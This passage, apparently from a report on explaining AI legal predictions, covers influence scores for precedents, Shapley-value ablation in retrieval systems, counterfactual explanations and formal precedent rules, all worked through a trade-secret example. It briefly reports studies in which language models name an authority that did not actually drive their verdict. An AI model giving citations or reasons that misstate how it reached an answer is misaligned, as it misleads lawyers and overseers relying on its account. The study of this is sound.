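The weight display in the trade-secret dispute listed precedents with a score for each, P1 above P2. P1's score could measure how much P1 changed the model during training, or how much the recommendation changes when P1 is included in the model's input. It could also represent P1's legal authority, which depends on which court decided it, whether a later court has overruled it, and how close its facts are to those of the new case. Experiments can measure the first two, but assessing P1's authority requires legal judgement.

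A score can accurately reflect a source's effect on a system's output but misrepresent its legal authority. Suppose the highest court overruled P1 last month. P1 still affects the predictions of a classifier trained last year, so a high training score would be accurate even though P1 no longer has any authority. Or suppose a research assistant retrieves a practitioner's article that summarises P1, but not P1 itself. Deleting the article changes the answer, so a display based on deletions would put the article at the top, even though it isn't binding, and leave P1 out.

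### Retraining without one case

The direct way to measure a precedent's effect on a prediction is to remove it from the training cases, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (Valvoda and Cotterell, 2024) used more than 8,000 training cases from the European Court of Human Rights, so testing each one this way would have meant training more than 8,000 further models. The paper instead used influence functions, which estimate the effect from a single trained model and which Koh and Liang had adapted to neural networks in 2017.

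The derivation starts from the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on one case. If the model gives probability p to the outcome the court reached, the loss is −log p, which is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p falls. Let θ stand for all the model's numerical settings, ℓ(z, θ) for the loss on case z, and L(θ) for the average loss over the N training cases plus a small penalty on extreme settings. The aim of training is to find θ*, the settings that minimise L(θ).

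Now give one precedent z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

L(θ) + ε · ℓ(z, θ)

Each case already has a weight of 1/N in the average, so setting ε to −1/N removes z altogether. Let θ(ε) be the settings that minimise this new sum. At a minimum the gradient, which is the list of slopes in every direction, is zero:

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε · ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is zero as well. At ε = 0 that gives

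H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z, θ*) = 0

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of L, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the minimum. Solving for dθ/dε shows how the settings shift when z gains weight:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

The last step is the chain rule. The loss on a new case z′ changes by its own slope times the shift in the settings:

influence(z, z′) = −∇ℓ(z′, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

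Multiplying this by −1/N estimates how much the loss on z′ would have changed if z had never been in the training data.

A model with one setting might have a curvature H of 2 and slopes of −0.6 for P1 and −0.5 for the new case. Both slopes are negative, so raising the setting would improve both predictions, which means P1 helps with the new case. The influence is −(−0.5 × ½ × −0.6) = −0.15. With 1,000 training cases, removing P1 would raise the loss on the new case by 0.00015, and a probability of 0.80 would fall to about 0.7999. One precedent among thousands hardly ever matters by itself, so researchers use the scores to rank precedents. A real model such as BERT has about 110 million settings, which would give H some 12 quadrillion entries, so programs use approximations.

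### Precedents that judges applied or distinguished

To compare these scores with what judges do, Valvoda and Cotterell sorted precedents in two ways. They call a precedent applied if the later case ended the same way and distinguished if it ended differently. They call it positive if the earlier court found a violation, and negative if the applicant alleged one and the court found none. In the trade-secret dispute, a win for the owner would make P1 an applied positive precedent and P2 a distinguished negative one.

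The labels come from comparing outcomes, without anyone reading the judges' arguments, so a case that a judge cites on a side issue counts as applied if both cases ended the same way.

The researchers also had to decide which earlier cases count as precedents. The narrow definition covers only the cases the judge cited, which gives 2,012 applied positive pairs of an earlier and a later case. The broad definition covers all earlier cases in which the applicant had claimed violations of the same Articles, which gives 643,377 pairs.

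They trained four classifiers: a simple type and a joint type, each built once on BERT and once on LEGAL-BERT. The simple type predicts only whether there was a violation, while the joint type also separates claims the Court rejected from claims nobody made. They then measured how well the ranking by influence agreed with the precedent labels, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

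| Classifier | F1 | Correlation, all precedents | Applied positive, same claims | Distinguished positive, same claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, BERT | 0.64 | 0.137 | 0.148 | −0.012 |
| Simple, LEGAL-BERT | 0.67 | 0.157 | 0.180 | −0.026 |
| Joint, BERT | 0.66 | 0.084 | 0.079 | 0.020 |
| Joint, LEGAL-BERT | 0.68 | 0.085 | 0.078 | 0.020 |

The highest correlation in the study was 0.180, under the broad definition. For precedents that judges cited, the highest was 0.013.

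The correlations of 0.013 for cited precedents and 0.180 for precedents with the same claims understate the agreement, because a yes-or-no label limits how high the correlation can go. If a share q of all pairs are precedents, and all of them rank above every other pair, the correlation is only √(3q(1 − q)). The study compared 8,344 training cases with 913 test cases, or about 7.6 million pairs, so perfect agreement would have given about 0.03 for cited precedents and 0.48 for those with the same claims. The measured values are a bit under half of the first limit and a bit over a third of the second. The agreement is therefore partial, and much of the gap between the two correlations comes from their different limits.

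The results for distinguished precedents are weaker, with correlations close to zero or negative. A classifier that only matches similar cases would produce this pattern, because a similar case with the opposite outcome would push its prediction towards the wrong result, whereas a judge can learn from such a case which difference mattered. Valvoda and Cotterell conclude that the models lack the legal understanding needed to distinguish cases. But on the narrow definition there were only 114 distinguished positive pairs and 79 distinguished negative ones, too few to support a firm conclusion.

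Classifiers that predicted better did not agree more closely with the judges. The one with the highest F1 had an overall correlation of 0.085, and the one with the lowest had 0.137. Four classifiers with F1 scores within four points of each other can't establish a general rule, but they do show that accuracy does not guarantee the right use of precedent. They are also small and of an older kind, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on the large language models that now draft legal texts.

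### How far to trust an influence score

A low correlation may mean that the model uses precedent differently from judges, but the scores may also be inaccurate. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training earlier, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. Even exact retraining gives unstable answers, since two models trained on the same data differ by chance. Removing one case at a time also misses the effect of groups of cases. If ten precedents state the same rule, the model can lose any one of them and still learn the rule.

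Sindlinger and colleagues tested the scores on small GPT-2-type language models. They picked a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained one model on all the text and another on the same text minus the sentences with that property. For questions that only the first model got right, they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the property. For one construction, up to 86 per cent did. The best figures for the other three constructions were between 30 and 51 per cent, and for facts they were 35 per cent on one collection of texts and 26 per cent on Wikipedia.

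Most of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the question in some way. With one leading method, 66 per cent of the top sentences for facts from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, for example Paris but not France. The legal counterpart would be a list of precedents that all mention trade secrets but mostly decide some other point. These models are tiny by current standards, and scores may behave differently in larger ones. There is also more than one way to compute a score, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make.

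Citations are an imperfect measure too. Santosh, Elganayni and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction*, note that a judge may cite a case because it is authoritative or merely because the drafter knows it well, and that no judgment can cite every relevant case. Scoring a model against the judge's citations would therefore penalise it for drawing on a relevant case the judge had left out.

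### Facts written after the decision

Medvedeva (2025), in *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, makes a more basic objection to Valvoda and Cotterell's study. The facts they gave the classifiers come from the published judgment, which exists only once the court has decided. The classifiers therefore predict nothing, and the influence scores explain "non-predictions". Santosh and colleagues concede the same about their own work on this court.

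The timing matters because the wording of the facts can reveal the outcome. A court that is about to find the owner's precautions adequate may describe the locks, passwords and training sessions at length, but give them only one sentence if it is about to find them inadequate. A classifier can then learn to predict the outcome from the length of the description. Influence scores would favour precedents with similar drafting, and they could describe the model accurately but be of no use to a lawyer whose case has not been decided.

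Valvoda and Cotterell accept that the facts contain superficial signs of the outcome, and suggest using briefs, the written arguments that lawyers file before the decision. Briefs would be free of the court's hindsight, but each is slanted towards its own side, so a dataset would need briefs from both. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) found another source in the short case summaries that the Court's Registry sends to the parties before the decision. These summaries also contain more than bare facts. In the sample printed in the paper, the Registry asks the parties whether the interference with their freedom was "prescribed by law", which gives a model the test to apply. But nobody could have worded the summaries to fit the judgment, because it did not yet exist.

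### Taking a precedent out of the file

With retrieval-augmented generation, a developer can measure the second kind of weight by ablation, which means rerunning the system without one of the retrieved documents. This requires no retraining or access to the model's settings. But the test is misleading when two authorities say the same thing, just as it is when a file repeats a fact.

Suppose that P3, a case later than P1, states the same rule, and the search finds both. The system gives these chances that the owner will win:

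| Precedents in the file | Predicted chance of a win |
|---|---|
| P1 and P3 | 0.80 |
| P3 only | 0.79 |
| P1 only | 0.78 |
| Neither | 0.40 |

Deleting P1 alone lowers the owner's chances by 0.01, and deleting P3 alone lowers them by 0.02, but deleting both precedents cuts them in half. A display based on single deletions would show two tiny bars, and a judge would conclude that neither precedent mattered. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), a study of how to select passages for a language model, gives an example of this redundancy failure.

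Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve part of the problem. The developer imagines adding the precedents one at a time, notes how much each adds, and averages over all possible orders. If P1 comes first, it raises the chance from 0.40 to 0.78, adding 0.38. If it comes second, it adds 0.01. The average is 0.195. P3 adds 0.39 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second, which averages 0.205. The two averages add up to the whole difference of 0.40.

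*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) describes the Shapley value as the only rule for dividing credit that meets four standard conditions. The credits must add up to the total score. Documents that always contribute equally must get equal credit, and a document that never changes the score must get none. If the score is the sum of two separate scores, each document's credit must be the sum of its credits for the two.

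The method requires a run for every possible file, and n documents form 2ⁿ of them. Ten documents require 1,024 runs and twenty require more than a million, and a system whose answers vary by chance needs several runs of each file. Developers therefore use a random sample of orderings or treat similar documents as one. For a written answer, they can also calculate a separate value for every word, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) does. This could show that one precedent had the most influence on the first paragraph and another on the second.

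Shapley values can still mislead a lawyer. A reader who saw a value of 0.195 for P1 might expect the owner's chances to fall by about that much if a higher court overruled it, but they would fall by only 0.01. The four probabilities in the table show that either precedent alone is enough. With a longer list, a developer could group the authorities by the point of law they support and delete one group at a time. *NyayaRAG* (2025) did something similar with Indian cases by leaving out all the precedents or all the statutes. Predictions got worse either way, and more so without the statutes, but these results are averages over many cases and do not show how much an authority counted in any one of them.

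Deleting a precedent from the file also doesn't remove what the model learned about it in training. If the model read P1 during training, part of P1's effect is already in the 0.40, so a famous precedent may score lower than an obscure one because the copy in the file adds little. Neither method accounts for the rank of the court. P3 scores slightly higher than P1 here, even if P3 is a lower court's decision that merely followed P1.

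### The outcome of a past case and its facts

A single score also does not show which part of a precedent had the effect. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the facts of past cases from their recorded decisions. They used 65 refund, warranty and claim requests under paraphrased policies of organisations such as Airbnb and Apple. All were close calls that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had sometimes approved and sometimes refused. The researchers gave the model three near-copies of each request as past cases and varied one part at a time.

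Changing only the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. Telling it not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect to 29.1 points. Three of the six Claude and GPT models in the study also followed the recorded decisions. The largest model in each family, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed no such effect, and in one version of the test Sol shifted slightly in the opposite direction.

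The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the researchers left out the recorded decisions, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests when shown past cases that deserved approval than when shown ones that deserved denial. The gap ranged from 13 to 41 points. In one request to DeepSeek, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. The model refused the refund all six times when the past cases involved no water at all or a cancelled stay. It granted the refund every time when they were weak complaints, such as a shower head that sprayed a little to one side.

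The same could happen in the trade-secret dispute. A precedent might involve an owner who had armed guards, encrypted every file and won. Those facts might lower the current owner's chances by making ordinary security measures look poor. If the precedent's recorded outcome raised those chances by the same amount, ablation would give the precedent a weight of zero. Yao and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the effect of the facts, and their results fit both. The model may be responding to what the new request lacks, which resembles distinguishing a precedent, or strong cases may raise its standard for approval, which would be a bias.

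The effects may be smaller with real precedents, which are seldom near-copies of the new case. The effect of the recorded decisions on DeepSeek fell from 39.6 points to 6.3 in a test that used near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The effect of the facts fell less, from 30.3 points to 16.7.

### A citation without a score

Many AI research assistants show no scores, so a lawyer has to infer what counted from the citations in the answer. A citation can be wrong because the case does not exist or because it does not say what the answer claims. Anyone can find either fault by looking up the case and reading it. Automatic checkers do part of this by searching a database for the case, but they may flag a real case as invented if the database is incomplete.

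Retrieval makes precise citation easier. In Engel and colleagues' experiments, models that worked from memory scored close to the minimum for their use of precedent because they could not supply specific references. Scores rose sharply once the models received passages from the Court's guide.

A citation can also be genuine and accurate but irrelevant to how the system reached its answer. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested this on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They instructed each model to name the authority behind its verdict, and the models named the right one in 66.7 to 100 per cent of answers. They then changed the authority but kept the facts the same.

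In the test closest to case law, models had to choose which of five statements of a ruling fitted an excerpt from an American judgment. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of the precedent in the excerpt with "Doe v. Roe". The models changed their choice in at most 21.7 per cent of cases, and one never did. This is not necessarily a fault, because the excerpt may have contained everything the model needed. As with P1 and P3, a small effect can mean that the information was available twice. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't distinguish a redundant citation from an ignored one.

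The result of their test on confidentiality agreements is harder to dismiss. They asked each model about one contractual obligation and then about another, and picked out the cases in which the correct answers differed. A model that followed the obligation it was asked about would have changed its verdict every time, but the models did so in only 50 to 66.7 per cent of cases. The test had only twelve such cases per model, and the models had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, which is small for 2026.

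### Weights built into the calculation

Valvoda and Cotterell suggested that a model should explicitly select the precedents it decides by. Santosh and colleagues built two systems of this kind for the European Court of Human Rights. The first combines an ordinary classifier with the outcomes of the most similar earlier cases:

p(final) = λ · p(classifier) + (1 − λ) · p(precedents)

To get p(precedents), the program gives each retrieved case a weight that shrinks with its distance from the new case, scales the weights to add up to 1, and sums those of the cases with the outcome in question. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the classifier gives the owner a 0.55 probability of winning. P1, which the owner won, has a weight of 0.7, and P2, which the owner lost, has a weight of 0.3. The result is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.61. The calculation shows that P1 contributes exactly 0.28 of this, so no further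 experiment is needed.

The other 0.33 comes from the classifier, whose training cases remain hidden. The weights measure similarity rather than authority. Santosh and colleagues trained the program to treat two cases as similar when the applicants had claimed violations of the same Articles, and the formula ignores the rank of the court and any later overruling. The formula uses only the facts and outcomes of the precedents, and leaves out the reasoning that a lawyer would rely on to follow or distinguish them.

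The second system feeds the retrieved outcomes into the classifier through several layers of attention. It predicted violations better, with an average F1 across the Articles of 69.1 out of 100, compared with 66.8 for the first system and 64.2 without precedents. But the formula no longer gives a number for each precedent's contribution, and the doubts about attention weights also apply to this system.

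### Doctrines on a roadmap

A doctrine is harder to take out than a precedent, because it isn't a single document. Engel and colleagues approached the question from the other side and varied how much doctrine they gave the system. They used 13 cases on freedom of assembly from the European Court of Human Rights, and seven language models (counting GPT-5 at low and high reasoning effort as two). Each model had to decide whether the state had violated the right and give reasons. There were six treatments:

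- the case summary alone;
- the summary with an outline of the doctrine, which asks in turn whether the right applies, whether the state interfered with it, and whether the interference was justified;
- the summary with similar passages from the Court's guide to its case law;
- the summary with material from a doctrine graph;
- the passages and the graph material side by side;
- a roadmap that GPT-5 had written from both.

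The doctrine graph is a network that links stages of the analysis to legal tests, and tests to questions and past rulings. A language model picks three to seven starting points that suit the case, and the program follows the links from there. It treats rulings one or two links away as primary authority and those three to five links away as supporting authority. A lawyer who saw these labels could easily think they describe the rank of the decisions, but they only record how far each ruling is from a starting point in the graph.

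| Treatment | Correct outcomes, all seven models | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary alone | 72.9% | 76.9% | 64.1% |
| Outline of doctrine | 74.9% | 76.9% | 77.0% |
| Passages | 80.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Graph | 87.2% | 92.3% | 87.2% |
| Passages and graph | 90.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Roadmap | 95.6% | 100% | 84.7% |

The roadmap raised accuracy by 22.7 percentage points over the summary alone. The last two columns matter most, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 finished their training before the Court decided any of the 13 cases and cannot have memorised the results. The roadmap did no better than plain passages for GPT-4o, and worse for DeepSeek-R1. Among the other models, the accuracy of GPT-5 at high effort fell from 84.7 to 53.9 per cent with the passages.

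With 13 cases, each one changes the score by almost eight percentage points. Answers may also have leaked into the test. The guide dates from 2025, after GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were trained, so the passages could include the Court's own account of some of the test cases. If they do, that would explain two perfect scores.

The roadmap marks each legal test as critical, important or routine and lists the questions likely to decide the case. GPT-5 assigns these weights before any model has reached a decision, as instructions to the model that writes the judgment. That model must treat the critical points in detail and may deal with the routine ones briefly. It could write three pages on whether a ban was necessary in a democratic society even if something else determined the result. To test whether the labels affect the outcome, a developer would have to swap them, for instance by marking necessity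 as routine, and see whether the outcome changes. The experiment compared whole treatments rather than individual labels, so it shows that the material as a whole affected the results, but not how much any one doctrine counted.

Engel and colleagues also asked whether better-reasoned judgments were more often correct. Language models graded each judgment on eight criteria, including depth of analysis and use of precedent, and the researchers combined the grades with automatic measures into a single score from 0 to 1. An increase of 0.1 in the score was associated with a 4.3 percentage point higher chance of a correct outcome. But the score explained little of the variation in outcomes. If one correct and one incorrect judgment were picked at random, the correct one would have the higher score about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Among the judgments written with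 passages alone, those with higher scores were, if anything, less often correct.

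## How does a counterfactual explanation work in law?

Lawyers already use counterfactuals to establish what caused a loss. Under the but-for test, an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. In the trade-secret dispute, the owner might claim compensation for a customer who left. If that customer was about to go out of business anyway, the owner would have lost them without the rival's product, and the claim fails. The test is known to fail when either of two causes would have been enough. If two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither counts as a cause under the test. Similarly, deleting one precedent has little effect when another states the same rule.

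To explain an AI recommendation counterfactually, a program starts with a different result and searches for the smallest change in the facts that would produce it. This reverses the but-for test, which involves removing a chosen fact and checking whether the result changes.

### The closest case with a different result

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. The explanation gives the result that would follow if some variables changed and all the others stayed the same. Ideally, the changed case is the one closest to the original that gets that result.

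A counterfactual statement describes only how the decision-maker behaves, and that behaviour may not make sense. Wachter and colleagues mention a man who trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn. It may be true that he would not have trusted her if she had been a Leo, but that is no evidence that star signs affect trustworthiness.

To find the closest case, the program looks for the changed case x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

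λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the case as it stands.
- f(x′) is the model's score for the changed case, and y′ is the score the program is aiming for. The squared difference is zero when the two are equal.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two cases.
- λ sets how much it costs to miss the target score, compared with the cost of changing the facts.

In training, the developer keeps the cases fixed and adjusts the model's settings. Here the settings stay fixed and the program adjusts the case.

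Suppose a classifier gives the owner a 0.80 chance of winning, the target is 0.40, and each changed fact adds 1 to the distance. The last three columns show the sum for three values of λ.

| Candidate | Score | Distance | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.60 | 16.00 |
| One fact changed | 0.60 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.40 | 5.00 |
| Two facts changed | 0.42 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.04 |

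When λ is 1, the unchanged case has the lowest sum, because missing the target adds less to the sum than changing even one fact. One change gives the lowest sum when λ is 10, and two changes do when λ is 100. The program therefore finds the case with the lowest sum for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats the search until the score is close enough to the target.

Anyone with access to the system can check a counterfactual explanation by entering the changed case. This is an advantage because, as Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, most current explanation methods do not guarantee that the explanation matches the model. But a single run cannot rule out that a smaller change would also have changed the outcome. The search for the smallest change may settle on a case that is only the best among similar cases, so Wachter and colleagues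 start it from several random points and keep the best result.

### Measuring the distance between cases

The formula does not specify d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each variable by that variable's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, and adding up the results. Suppose five past owners had told 2, 5, 10, 20 and 60 outsiders about their secrets. The median is 10, the differences from it are 8, 5, 0, 10 and 50, and the median of those differences is 8. Raising the number of outsiders from 10 to 26 would therefore add 16 / 8 = 2 to d.

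A different distance formula can give a very different answer. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and admission test score. They then asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. When they used the plain sum of squared changes, the answer was a grade average of 8.4 and a test score of 20.6, although American grade averages normally stop at around 4. With the distance they recommend, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the test score rose to 34.9. The first formula counted a one-point change in grade average the same as a one-point change in test score.

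Legal factors are mostly yes-or-no facts, and the recommended formula does not work for these. If fewer than half of the past cases involved a non-disclosure agreement, the median and the median absolute deviation are both 0, so the program would have to divide by zero. The median absolute deviation is also 0 if more than half did. Statistics cannot determine whether removing the agreement is a bigger change than making the product open to reverse engineering, so somebody must decide.

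The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much a case has changed legally. If "the owner locked the laboratory" becomes "the landlord locked the laboratory", only one word has changed, but the owner may no longer have taken any security measures. Zhang and Ashley recommend testing language models on contrasts of this kind, such as measures taken by someone other than the plaintiff. A lawyer can also rewrite a whole paragraph without changing anything legally significant.

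One can also measure the distance between the two texts inside the model, using the numbers it computes for each. But those numbers may not reflect the distinctions that the law draws. Zhang and Ashley used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, and looked for the feature that best signalled each CATO factor. In the smallest of their three models, the same feature best signalled both the factor for a product that people could reverse-engineer and the factor for a defendant who had reverse-engineered it.

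Facts also depend on one another. If the rival did reverse-engineer the product, then the product was open to reverse engineering, so a changed case that keeps the first fact but drops the second is impossible. Removing the non-disclosure agreement might also remove the evidence that the rival knew the information was confidential, which is a separate factor in CATO. Wachter and colleagues deliberately treat the variables as independent. They argue that a model of how facts cause one another is very hard to build and explain, and that independence is a sensible assumption for someone checking their data for mistakes. For example, a clerk can mistype an income without mistyping an age. Their argument is weaker when the question is what would have happened if the parties had behaved differently.

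### Which changes are worth reporting

A decision usually has more than one counterfactual. Several changes may be equally close, and the closest may be of no use to the person who receives it, so Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different ones. They list three purposes for an explanation: helping the person understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time.

In a lawsuit, the third purpose mostly doesn't apply, because the facts are in the past. The rival can't go back and refuse to sign the agreement, though his company may draft its next one differently. A party who learns that an earlier date on a document would have won the case may even be tempted to forge the date. Contesting the decision is the more useful purpose. If the rival believes that someone forged his signature, he will want to know whether proving it would change the result. Here it would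 not, because P1 favours the owner even without an agreement.

A change that would be improper as advice can still be valuable as evidence. In the law-school experiment, the counterfactuals for Black students included being white, which shows that the network's predictions depended on race. A developer who blocked such changes to keep the advice sensible would also hide the bias. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because the same network's counterfactuals for white students changed only their test scores. An auditor therefore needs a search that can change any fact, although a litigant may be best served by one limited to facts he can dispute.

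### Hypotheticals and the a fortiori rule

Lawyers choose counterfactual cases by comparing them with decided ones. HYPO, a program that Rissland and Ashley developed in the 1980s for American trade-secret law, did this using dimensions, which are facts that can favour a side more or less strongly, such as the number of outsiders who knew the secret or the strength of the security measures. A lawyer can create a hypothetical by moving a case along a dimension, for example by doubling the number of outsiders. CATO, HYPO's successor, mostly replaced dimensions with yes-or-no factors.

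HYPO and CATO produced the arguments that good lawyers might exchange, but they did not calculate who should win. In 2011 the philosopher John Horty proposed formal models of when earlier decisions force a result. Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, sets out the simpler one, known as the result model. Suppose side s won precedent P. Then P forces a win for s in a new case N if N has every factor for s that P had, and no factor against s that P lacked:

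pro(P) ⊆ pro(N) and con(N) ⊆ con(P)

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The rule is a form of a fortiori reasoning, because if s won the weaker case, s must win the stronger one. Prakken proves that the rule is equivalent to saying that a precedent forces its own result in the new case exactly when it cannot be distinguished.

The same rule works with dimensions, such as the number of outsiders told. If the owner in P1 had told 20 outsiders and still won, P1 covers a new owner who told 10. If the new owner had told 21, the rival could distinguish P1, and it would no longer cover her. This counterfactual is exact, but only about P1. The court would be free to decide for the rival, but he would not automatically win.

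### The dispute with its facts changed

The table applies the rule to several versions of the trade-secret dispute. The last column gives invented scores for the classifier that has learned to favour the owner's law firm.

| Change to the case | Result under P1 and P2 | Classifier's chance of a win for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| None | owner wins (P1) | 0.80 |
| Product open to reverse engineering | open | 0.60 |
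| No non-disclosure agreement | owner wins (P1) | 0.58 |
| Both of the above | rival wins (P2) | 0.42 |
| No security measures | open | 0.80 |
| Another law firm represents the owner | owner wins (P1) | 0.38 |

If competitors can reverse-engineer the product, the rival can distinguish P1, where they could not. The rival can't rely on P2 either, because the owner who lost that case had no agreement, while this owner does. So neither precedent decides the case. If there is also no agreement, the facts match those of P2, and the rival must win.

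If only the agreement is removed, the owner still wins. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, call this kind of explanation semi-factual, meaning that it identifies a fact that could have been different without changing the outcome. This is the most useful explanation for the rival with the disputed signature.

The four factors can be present or absent in 16 combinations. P1 forces a win for the owner in four of them, P2 forces a win for the rival in two, and the other ten are open. A lawyer can therefore ask what would have freed the court to decide for the rival, and what would have forced it to. One change would have freed the court, either adding reverse engineering or removing the security measures. Forcing it would have taken two changes, and only one pair works. A classifier's scores don't show this difference, because every combination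 gets a score. Its 0.60 for the first changed case looks like a mild preference for the owner, and nothing on the screen would show that no precedent supports it.

More precedents would close some of the gaps, but the a fortiori rule covers only cases at least as strong as a decided one. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) models this reasoning as a classifier whose results users can trace back to cases, and suggests using the classifier to analyse opaque predictors. The paper leaves analogies that go beyond the rule to future work.

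The answers also depend on how a lawyer reads the precedents. The result model counts every factor that favoured the winner, while Horty's reason model counts only those on which the court based its ruling. Suppose the court in P2 had ruled that reverse engineering was enough to defeat an owner with security measures, whether or not the owner had told outsiders. Under the reason model, P2 would then also force a loss for an owner who had told nobody, a case that the result model leaves open. Somebody has to read the judgment to choose between the two readings.

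A missing fact can also be ambiguous. CATO has one factor for an owner who took security measures and another, favouring the defendant, for an owner who took none. Removing the measures from a case might therefore mean deleting the first factor, or deleting it and adding the second. If the file doesn't mention security, only the deletion may be justified. According to Prakken, Horty suggests deciding this separately for each factor, as Aleven did when he built CATO.

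Precedents can contradict each other too. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which the plaintiff won one case and lost another that was stronger for her. Both precedents can then govern a third case, so the rule requires each side to win. To resolve the conflict, a lawyer would have to ask which court was higher and which decision came later, but the lists of factors do not include this.

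### Explaining a result that no precedent forces

In an open case, an explanation can still show what a court would have to accept. *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (Prakken and Ratsma, 2022) describes a method that builds an argument for a prediction from the cases in the training data. One side cites the most similar case with the predicted outcome, the other points out the differences, and the first tries to show that those differences don't matter.

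A party can do this in two main ways. The first is to argue that a new factor replaces a missing one. In Prakken and Ratsma's example, the defendant in the precedent had deceived the owner, while the defendant in the new case bribed an employee, and both are questionable ways to obtain a secret. The second is to argue that one difference cancels out another. In the running example with reverse engineering added, the owner cites P1, the rival objects that competitors can take the product apart, and the owner replies that the rival had signed an agreement. The explanation then depends on a single assumption, that the agreement outweighs the possibility of reverse engineering, which the rival's lawyer can attack directly.

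The method's weakness is that it will produce a winning argument for any prediction, including a wrong one, as long as the training data contain a precedent that one side can cite. If nothing offsets a difference between the precedent and the current case, the reply is that the difference doesn't matter. Prakken and Ratsma admit that this is a weak justification, but argue that it at least shows the user what the prediction requires. A judge should therefore examine the argument's assumptions and give no weight to the fact that an argument exists.

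Prakken and Ratsma tested the method on data about mushrooms, a company's customers and university admissions. The average prediction had between 77 and 106 equally good precedents to cite, depending on the dataset. Even among predictions that no precedent settled outright, the average was between 6 and 19. If a tool shows only one of them, the choice of which one is largely arbitrary.

The precedents did help somewhat in identifying mistakes. In the admissions data, 95 per cent of the classifier's correct predictions had a precedent without relevant differences, compared with 69 per cent of its incorrect ones. In the full customer data, the figures were 97 and 94 per cent, a gap too small to be of much use. Those data contained many contradictory cases, so there was usually a precedent to support a prediction in either direction. None of the three collections consists of court decisions,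 and the percentages may differ for real case law.

Replies that substitute one factor for another need a way to tell which factors serve the same purpose. CATO uses a hierarchy, in which bribery and deception both support the broader conclusion that the defendant used questionable means. Researchers disagree about whether such intermediate conclusions should also determine which precedents bind. In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon reports that including the hierarchy in the model forces a result in some cases that would otherwise be open, and leaves others open that would otherwise have a forced result. He argues that intermediate factors should help explain a result but play no part in forcing it. A developer who takes the other view would produce different counterfactuals from the same precedents.

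Language models can follow such a hierarchy, but not reliably. Zhang and colleagues describe an open model from OpenAI that classified identical products as a significant difference between two disputes. It missed another factor in the precedent, the defendant's use of invasive techniques, which supported the same legal issue by a different route. The length of a model's reasoning does not indicate its quality. On questions about whether a party could emphasise or explain away a single difference, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right, perhaps because the harder questions took longer.

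### One charge rather than another

Criminal courts often choose between several possible charges. A contrastive explanation gives the reason one fits and another does not. For example, a prosecutor might explain that a man committed theft rather than robbery because he used no force. This also implies the counterfactual that the charge would have been robbery if he had pushed the shopkeeper.

*GLARE* (Yang, Deng and Dou, 2025) describes a system that compares charges in this way for Chinese criminal cases. A language model first proposes some charges. For each one, a program adds the three most similar charges from the same chapter of the criminal code, three from other chapters, and the three that most often appear alongside it in past cases. The model then receives five precedents with reasoning that explains why the correct charge applied and the similar ones did not. While comparing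 the charges, the model can also search the web for legal details, such as the threshold at which an offence becomes more serious.

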